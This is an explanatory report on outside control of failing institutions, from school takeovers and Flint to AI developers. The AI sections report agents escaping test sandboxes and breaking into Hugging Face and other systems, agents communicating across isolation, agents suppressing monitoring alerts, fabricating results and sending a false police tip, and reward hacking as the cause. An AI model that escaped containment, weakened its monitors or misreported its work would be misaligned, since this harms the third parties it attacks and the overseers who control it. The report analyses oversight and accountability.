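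Teachers have also left. A University of Houston report, described in KEDT's *Houston ISD has seen increased enrollment decline, workforce shifts under state takeover* (2026), found that the number of first-year teachers had risen by nearly 65% since 2023, while the most experienced group had shrunk. The district had about 100 uncertified teachers just before the takeover, a little over 1,000 in its first year, and about twice that in its second. Test scores rose anyway, perhaps because a standardised curriculum depends less on the teacher's experience. But from autumn 2027 a state law will bar uncertified teachers from leading core classes, so the district will have to certify or replace many of them.

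The largest doubt is whether Houston can afford to continue. Half of its schools spent an extra $700,000 each, or about $2,200 more per pupil, according to Dey and Reid. The loss of pupils cost the district about $190 million in state funding. The district took nearly $450 million from its reserves in the first two years, laid off about 1,500 central-office staff and cut 85 bus routes. Because its reserves are limited, it will eventually have to find more money or spend less on the reforms, and the results so far don't show what would happen then.

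Miles attributes the fall in enrolment to a national decline, lower immigration and families moving, and notes that two nearby districts lost a larger share of their pupils. Enrolment was already falling before 2023, but the decline has since sped up, and Dey and Reid found it faster than in other large urban districts. Some parents told the Houston Chronicle that they had withdrawn their children largely because of Miles's changes. In an excerpt in Off the Kuff's *Checking in on HISD's status*, one mother describes a third-grader who came home crying after days of worksheets without a break. Neither a few such accounts nor test scores can show how common the problem is.

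The ACLU of Texas, the Houston NAACP and the League of United Latin American Citizens object on different grounds. They complained to the US Justice Department that the state had taken voting power from communities of color. Better scores do not resolve that complaint, because someone can believe the schools have improved and still think voters should choose who runs them. Voters may also have to wait for local control to return. The state requires the district to eliminate repeated failing grades at every school first, and ABC13 Houston's *Houston ISD's state takeover timeline could face step back* (2026) reported four newly failing elementary schools.

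### Special measures in English hospitals

In 2013 Bruce Keogh, then medical director of England's National Health Service (NHS), reviewed 14 hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. They were chosen because their death rates had been higher than expected for two years in a row. The government put 11 of them into "special measures", which gave each trust an improvement director and a partnership with a stronger trust. Several also changed their leaders.

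Like the 250 unlucky organisations in the earlier example, trusts chosen for high death rates will tend to have lower ones later, even without intervention. Two bad years are better evidence of a lasting problem than one, but they don't remove this effect. A fall in death rates at these trusts is therefore weak evidence that special measures saved lives, unless it exceeds the fall at trusts that started with similar rates but weren't put in special measures.

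Inspectors' ratings depend less on luck, because inspectors look at how a hospital works. But the inspectors knew which trusts were in special measures, and the regulator they worked for also recommended when a trust should enter and leave. Leaving also didn't guarantee that a trust's problems were fixed for good. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, one of the original 11 trusts, left special measures in 2014 and was back in 2017.

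The regime also strained staff and budgets. Staff interviewed for a 2023 evaluation by Naomi Fulop and colleagues described the emotional toll of their trust being labelled as failing. A bad reputation can also make it harder to recruit the doctors and nurses a hospital needs to recover. Hiring them costs money, so a hospital can increase its deficit while improving its care. In 2016 the NHS added separate special measures for finances, and a trust could be in both kinds at once.

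### Consent decrees and the police

When the US Justice Department finds a pattern of unlawful policing, it can negotiate a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement like the one over Rikers Island. A monitor usually tracks compliance, but the police chief stays in charge, so a decree is milder than a takeover.

Research suggests that decrees reduce some of the harm they are aimed at. Li Sian Goh (2020) found that decrees with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer killings by police. Zachary Powell and colleagues (2017) studied 23 places under decrees and found modestly fewer civil rights lawsuits. However, the number of lawsuits can fall either because officers behave better or because they stop fewer people.

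The distinction matters because less policing may mean more crime. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) studied the investigations that come before most decrees. Crime fell slightly after most of them. But Devi and Fryer estimated that investigations caused almost 900 additional homicides over two years in five cities where they had followed a widely publicised incident of police violence. Their main explanation was that officers had sharply reduced their contact with the public. In Chicago, contact fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

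The effect of the investigations is hard to isolate in these five cities, because the incident, the protests and the investigation came close together. In January 2016, weeks after the Justice Department announced its investigation in Chicago, officers there also had to start filling in a longer form for each stop. The estimated effect of the investigations may therefore include effects of other events. Even so, outside scrutiny does risk causing a large fall in police activity, which a monitor who counts only complaints and uses of force could mistake for success.

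### Flint's water

Flint, Michigan, is the strongest case of harm from a takeover. The city was close to insolvency. State-appointed emergency managers ran it from December 2011 to April 2015, with the powers of both the mayor and the council.

Flint had long bought treated water from Detroit. In 2013 it decided to join a new regional pipeline, and the emergency manager chose the Flint River as a cheaper source until the pipeline was ready. The city switched in April 2014 without adding the chemicals that keep old pipes from corroding, and lead got into the drinking water. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, and colleagues found that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, which researchers have linked to the switch, killed at least 12 people.

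Residents complained about the water almost immediately. In March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, rejected this as too expensive. The next month the state declared the financial emergency over and lent Flint $7 million on the condition that the city not return to Detroit's water without state approval. The takeover had succeeded by the state's financial test, but the water was still unsafe, and Flint did not switch back until October 2015.

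In March 2016, the governor's inquiry, the Flint Water Advisory Task Force, held the state's environmental department primarily responsible because it had wrongly told the city that it did not need to control corrosion. But the task force also found that emergency managers had made key decisions, including using the river and delaying the return to Detroit's water. It concluded that replacing elected officials had removed the checks and public accountability that normally come with such decisions, and that the state was accountable for what its managers did.

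The takeover was only partly to blame for the contamination. Elected officials in a nearly bankrupt city might also have chosen the river, and Flint's mayor publicly supported the switch. The council had voted to join the new pipeline, but it had not voted to use river water in the meantime. An elected government would have received the same bad advice about corrosion.

The takeover is more clearly to blame for how long the crisis lasted. People who drank the water could vote out the council but not Ambrose. The council had asked to switch back about seven months before the switch happened. An elected council with real power might have changed its mind about switching back once it saw the cost, but it would have had a much stronger reason to investigate the complaints.

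Michigan's voters had also rejected an earlier emergency manager law in a November 2012 referendum. Within weeks, the legislature passed a replacement with spending attached, which protected it from another referendum. Flint is therefore also a warning about takeovers that people have no practical way to refuse.

### Money, new leaders, narrow tasks and local power

The school takeovers come closest to a fair comparison of what makes outside control work. The table gives maths results where estimates exist.

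| District | Spending compared with the state | Formal local power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | Did not rise faster | Teacher teams in schools; local board members later | Up 0.21 over seven years |
| Springfield | Fell | Local officials on the board | Up, by an uncertain amount |
| Holyoke | Fell somewhat | Little | Down 0.22 over four years |
| Southbridge | Rose | Little | Down 0.22 over three years |
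| Houston | No comparison, but extra money for about half the schools | None in the appointed board's design | Ratings up sharply; no estimate of the takeover's effect |

(Springfield's spending figure is for the whole district, not only the schools in the partnership.)

Extra money is neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover to improve schools. Lawrence improved even though its spending per pupil rose by 5.7% in two years, less than the state average of 6.5%, while Southbridge spent more and got worse. In Houston, extra money came with a new curriculum and longer days, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

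New leadership can't explain the differences either, because all five places got new leaders. The quality of those leaders may matter a great deal, though. Southbridge's first receiver went on leave after a year, an interim replacement followed, and a third person took over in the middle of the next school year. But this is one district, and an organisation in worse condition may also find it harder to keep a good leader.

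Schueler, Nigro and Wang suggest that local power made the difference in Massachusetts. In Lawrence and Springfield, teachers and local representatives could make some decisions, whereas in Holyoke and Southbridge they mostly gave advice. The idea is sensible, because local staff have to carry out the reforms, but the evidence for it is thin. If two of four districts succeed by chance, there is a one in six chance that they will be the two with the most local power. The researchers also looked at other differences between the districts, which made it more likely that at least one would match the results by chance. Local consent may also depend on circumstances, since it is easier to share power in a district where teachers and officials already get on. Houston's ratings also rose without much local power, at least for three years.

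When outsiders have a narrow task, the effects are clearer but mixed. Outsiders seem fairly good at improving finances, which they can measure and change directly. Flint's managers had a mainly financial task, and the damage came from something outside that task. Monitoring under a police decree carries a similar risk if it covers use of force but not crime. Narrow tasks therefore need someone who watches for harm elsewhere and can stop a decision that causes it.

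None of these studies can fully separate the four explanations, because governments changed several things together and chose where to intervene. A firm trigger could provide better evidence. Under the Texas rule, a school that narrowly fails for a fifth year is probably much like one that narrowly passes, so researchers could compare what happens to their districts afterwards. Texas has replaced too few boards for this to work yet. Even with more cases, the comparison would measure only the combined effect of all the changes. To find out whether new leaders matter more than money, a state would have to give some failing districts only the money, preferably choosing them by lottery.

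## Control failures at AI developers and the outside checks they have accepted

A bank's controls mostly have to catch mistakes and dishonesty by people. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need controls on the models as well. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools and sometimes the internet. An agent that can't finish a task by permitted means may try others, including bypassing the control that stops it.

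### Controls at a frontier developer

Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computers. As a preventive control, they run these tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what code the model runs can do and often have no internet connection.

Monitoring is the main detective control. Software records what agents do, along with the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. Most of this monitoring is automated, since a company may run tens of thousands of agents at once.

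Developers also set release thresholds by deciding in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without extra protection, then test each model for them. Companies' written frameworks combine thresholds for extreme risks with capability tests and safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Committees oversee these decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group whose leaders serve one-year terms.

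A release threshold protects the public from a model that the company is about to sell, but does much less about one that causes harm while the company is still testing it, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. Most of the intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come mainly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

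| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised communication and internet access by agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get internet access again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
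| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were behind the intrusion.

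*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also got into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

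OpenAI had better controls than the ones it used in these tests. It was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but did not do so here. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the protections it gives customers reduced its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Boeing made a similar mistake when it improved its anti-fraud programme without extending it far enough into its factories.

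The warnings also did not reach the people who needed them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. They treated the problem as a security fault, fixed that fault and restarted the tests. The underlying cause was that some agents had earned rewards in training for completing tasks by improper means, which made them more likely to do it again.

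OpenAI responded by locking away the research model, pausing some training of models it meant to release, and moving staff to safety and security. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also says it has clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

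Under one of the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, as Victoria did with Crown's casino licence. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no reason to stop it. Had the new rule been in force and the system graded the alert as severe, they would have needed a reason not to stop.

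It is harder to know whether the repairs work. Wijk and colleagues, from two nonprofits that study AI risks (METR and Redwood Research), spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October, Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, KSL reported.

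Some of these incidents share a cause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its earlier report that misconfigured test environments at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed that an environment at Irregular had mistakenly given its models internet access. These incidents are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence of bad controls, although each company was responsible for checking its supplier.

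METR has documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A review published by METR and Redwood Research in October found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's agents had twice weakened its monitoring in October, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*.

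### Decisions to hold a model back

A developer's own controls have also stopped a planned release. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. ITPro reported in its headline that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

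This is good evidence that OpenAI's release control can override a commercial plan, but weak evidence about the controls that failed in July, because the research model behind most of that intrusion would never have reached a release decision.

In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Because the delay came before the model existed, it could reduce risks in testing as well as after release. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can choose when to end it, whereas an activity cap like the one the Federal Reserve put on Wells Fargo stays until an outside body is satisfied.

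### Persistent failure or better detection

The number of disclosed incidents can rise even as a company's controls improve. Suppose a company has 40 incidents in six months, notices 10% of them and discloses those four. It then extends its monitoring. Over the next six months it has 20 incidents, notices 80% of them and discloses those 16, four times as many as before.

Something like this probably happened in 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent months after the July incident reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations the agents had affected. Disclosures from such a review are weak evidence of whether controls got worse. The same caution applies to the 80 incidents that, according to ITPro, California counts in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It also applies to the review METR and Redwood published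 in October, which assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and so isn't evidence that OpenAI's later repairs failed.

Better detection doesn't explain the July incident itself, though. OpenAI had detected the problem in May and again in June. It repaired the environment in early July, but by its own timeline agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day it lists the repair as complete. The same control had failed again after an attempted fix, this time with much worse results. OpenAI also did badly by the comparison Michael Hsu proposed for banks, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. Anthropic did better on the false police tip, which it disclosed voluntarily.

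It is less clear that this was persistent failure in the sense used for banks, where the bank has usually ignored or failed to carry out a regulator's instruction. The warnings to OpenAI came from its own staff and tools, and no outside body had told it to fix anything. But if the test required such an instruction, it would be almost impossible to meet where no regulator has the job of giving one.

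The two October cases are better evidence of persistence in one respect, because they came after OpenAI had promised stronger monitoring. However, they involved the monitors, not the sandbox, and OpenAI disclosed them within weeks. The record therefore shows both repeated failure at OpenAI and better detection across the industry, but it is impossible to tell from the published counts how much of each there was.

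A developer that repairs a sandbox will soon put a more capable model in it, whereas a bank that repairs its payment controls will process much the same kind of payments next year. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that under current systems, developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A control can therefore fail again even if the company did everything it promised after the last failure, and 300 clean tests with one model are weak evidence about the next.

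METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would help distinguish between the explanations, especially if each record showed when the incident began, who first noticed it and when. If the delay between an incident beginning and somebody noticing it fell over time, that would be good evidence of better detection.

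### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The 308-word text commits the companies to four layers of control, and on 3 December they agreed dates with the administration for some of the work (CNA, 2026).

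| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent unintended access to computer systems | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
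| Independent board committee | Receive reports and make sure that faults are fixed | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The structure is sensible and close to the Three Lines Model. It also gives auditors a route to the board, so managers can't ignore an unwelcome report without the directors knowing.

But the companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for having minimum standards, which the auditors need to audit against. The published commitment is also to "minimum internal standards", so a company could pass by setting itself an easy test. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may solve this in time. For now, Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, the accord specifies neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

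The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach that came as calls for regulation grew.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that generations of models are now only weeks apart. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had included more specific guidelines on testing and transparency.

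The best argument for starting with voluntary measures is that nobody yet knows what good standards for these controls look like, and a bad rule could be hard to remove. This is a reason to delay detailed technical rules, but a weak reason to leave out a duty to report failures, since a developer can report a failure without knowing which kind of sandbox is best. The signatories themselves accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

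### Anthropic's evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with ongoing access like an employee's. On 12 September, Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" the same day.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators should be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

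Anthropic will pay Accenture directly at first, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This creates the usual conflict of interest when a company pays its own monitor. Accenture has a second conflict because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

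On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Anthropic and Accenture's joint business group seems hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. Accenture has more staff and more experience of large organisations than any AI safety nonprofit, which may explain the choice but doesn't remove the conflict.

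Anthropic has also discussed a role for METR, which would pay for its own work. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, an evaluator with enough expertise will often have some connection to the companies. Having several evaluators with different connections would help, since they are less likely to share the same bias.

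### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
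| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by reward | Records and versions of the model from that run; a second study of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a longer study intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

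These are useful studies by capable organisations, but they fall short of what Altman promised. The fixed-length engagements last weeks or months, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to.

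OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Some limits are also legitimate, because an evaluator who sees everything could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the nuclear regulator's resident inspectors see commercially sensitive plants every day, and the regulator manages that risk without letting plant owners choose the inspectors.

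The terms on publication are better than those on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

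The earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring was stronger on access but weaker on disclosure. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and the two had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A good arrangement would combine this review's access with Apollo's right to explain what is missing, and add a return visit to check the fixes.

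### The staff OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

The three say the reasons OpenAI gave were pretexts. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said he was told orally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. In their joint letter, they warned that such dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI, according to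 The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter's point about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and repeated the commitment to outside assessors.

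The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details, and companies often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. But even if the dismissals were justified, they can make other staff too cautious, because employees who don't know exactly what is prohibited will probably also avoid things that are allowed.

The limits on contact make this worse. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Rikers Island, the monitor learned about the jail's short-lived arson unit from an anonymous source. An OpenAI employee who wanted to give Apollo a similar tip could not be confident of doing so without OpenAI finding out.

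### What happens if a company fails

Suppose an external auditor finds that a company leaves half of its internal tests unmonitored. Under the accord, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which must make sure managers fix it. If the board agrees, the arrangement works well, and probably faster than a regulator would.

Suppose the directors put off repairs that would delay an important model by two months. The accord has no deadline for repairs, no penalty and no limit on what the company may train or release in the meantime. None of its four layers requires the auditor to tell the government or the public. After Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House said that notification and repair were "not optional", but it did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

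An embedded evaluator might learn of the same fault and publish it. That could embarrass the company in front of customers and investors, which may sometimes be enough to make it fix the fault. But Transluce could not publish results about an internal-only model, and the July incident mainly involved such a model. A company can also replace a critical evaluator when its contract ends.

None of these outsiders can order a company to stop a training run, hire staff or change its managers, so they are at most monitors. If nobody acts, the company keeps operating with the same broken control, much as troubled housing agencies kept their managers when HUD did nothing. Any stronger measure must come from a court, regulator or prosecutor with powers that the accord didn't create.

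## Legal powers over an AI developer whose controls fail

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law written for taking over an AI developer whose controls keep failing. An outsider who wanted to act today would have to use consumer protection law, charity law or one of the new statutes on AI. These laws mostly give outsiders the power to demand information, impose fines and restrict products.

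### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents acted without permission. The first of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

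The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the risk unsafe testing poses to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs its value to society.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, but some of the incidents were serious. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems,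 a library of shared software, in May and June. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company also denied obstructing the investigation. OpenAI said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

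The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, although Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Raising it as a defence may even help the state, because the attack was easier to foresee if every lab knew that agents might escape.

No court has yet ruled on either claim. The state wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, return money it obtained unfairly and pay civil penalties. The lists of requested relief in IBTimes UK and EconoTimes don't include a monitor or a receiver, but the complaint's title includes "other equitable relief", which is broad enough for the state to ask for either later.

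The penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the judge counts as one violation. With two companies named as defendants, the maximum is $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, and about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack does. If OpenAI misled a million customers and each customer counts as one violation, the maximum is $5 billion. Judges must consider how persistent the misconduct was when they set the amount, so repetition can raise the penalty.

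An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. He added that the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal more about what happened, though a settlement might prevent that.

Repetition matters for such an order too, because the state generally has to show that the violations are likely to recur. More than 80 losses of control are good evidence of this, unless most happened before OpenAI's repairs. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta also cites agents suppressing monitoring alerts, which OpenAI reported in October.

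If OpenAI intentionally violated the order, the state could seek up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. That is about $2.2 million a year for one broken control, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Ordinary contempt fines in California are smaller, at up to $1,000 each. A judge can also jail people who defy an order, though Swain saw little use in that at Rikers Island. A judge whose orders kept failing would soon need something stronger.

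### Whether the judge could appoint a receiver

Section 17203 of the California Business and Professions Code, *Injunctive Relief* (2023), is part of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It lets a judge make any orders, "including the appointment of a receiver", that may be necessary to prevent an unfair practice or to restore money or property that someone obtained through it. The first purpose would suit a receiver who repairs an organisation, and the second would suit one who preserves its assets.

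Section 12527 of the Government Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, fits only the asset-preserving kind. It applies to every case the attorney general brings in the name of the people of California, and it allows a receiver if the court finds both of these things:

- The attorney general has a reasonable probability of proving at trial that the defendant obtained property by unlawful means.
- A receiver would help to maintain, preserve, operate or recover that property so that it can go back to the people it came from.

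To meet these conditions, California would have to identify money that OpenAI probably obtained unlawfully, such as revenue from subscriptions it sold on false promises about safety. The receiver would then have to protect that money, which has little to do with repairing a sandbox.

The law is unsettled on whether the two conditions also apply to a receiver whose job is to prevent an unfair practice. Section 12527 is "cumulative to all other provisions of law", which suggests that section 17203 keeps its own, wider scope. OpenAI could reply that section 12527 covers "every action" by the attorney general and therefore limits the receivers that other laws allow. The first reading seems better, because a test about recovering property makes little sense where there is no property to recover.

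There is no well-known case in which a California court used section 17203 to put a receiver in charge of reforming a large, solvent company. The nearest precedents come from other laws. Under California's housing law, judges can appoint receivers to repair dangerous buildings when the owners won't. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case against three companies over lead paint, an appeals court told the trial judge to hold a hearing on appointing a suitable receiver for a fund to make homes safe. The receiver would have been in charge of the clean-up but not of the companies, and the case later settled.

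California has more experience with monitors. Its antitrust settlement with the hospital group Sutter Health, which a court approved in 2021, required a monitor for at least ten years. A settlement with OpenAI could also require a monitor, without anyone having to decide what section 17203 means.

Even if the judge has the power to appoint a receiver, there is little reason to use it yet. Swain turned to a receiver at Rikers Island only after nine years of court orders, and the judge in this case has not yet issued an order that OpenAI could disobey.

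### The agreements with California and Delaware

Bonta also has power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a new for-profit corporation under that nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for promises.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the most important safety power to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

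The attorney general's own rights are weaker. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review those changes, but the memorandum doesn't provide for experts to investigate a safety incident. Disputes go to the court in San Francisco. The memorandum contains no deadline for repairing a broken safety control, no fixed penalty, and no stronger measure for a second breach.

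Neither claim in the November suit is for breach of this memorandum. The meetings held under it also don't seem to have given Bonta what he wanted, since he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. He alleges that the company answered the subpoenas it received with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, regular meetings are a poor substitute for access to records.

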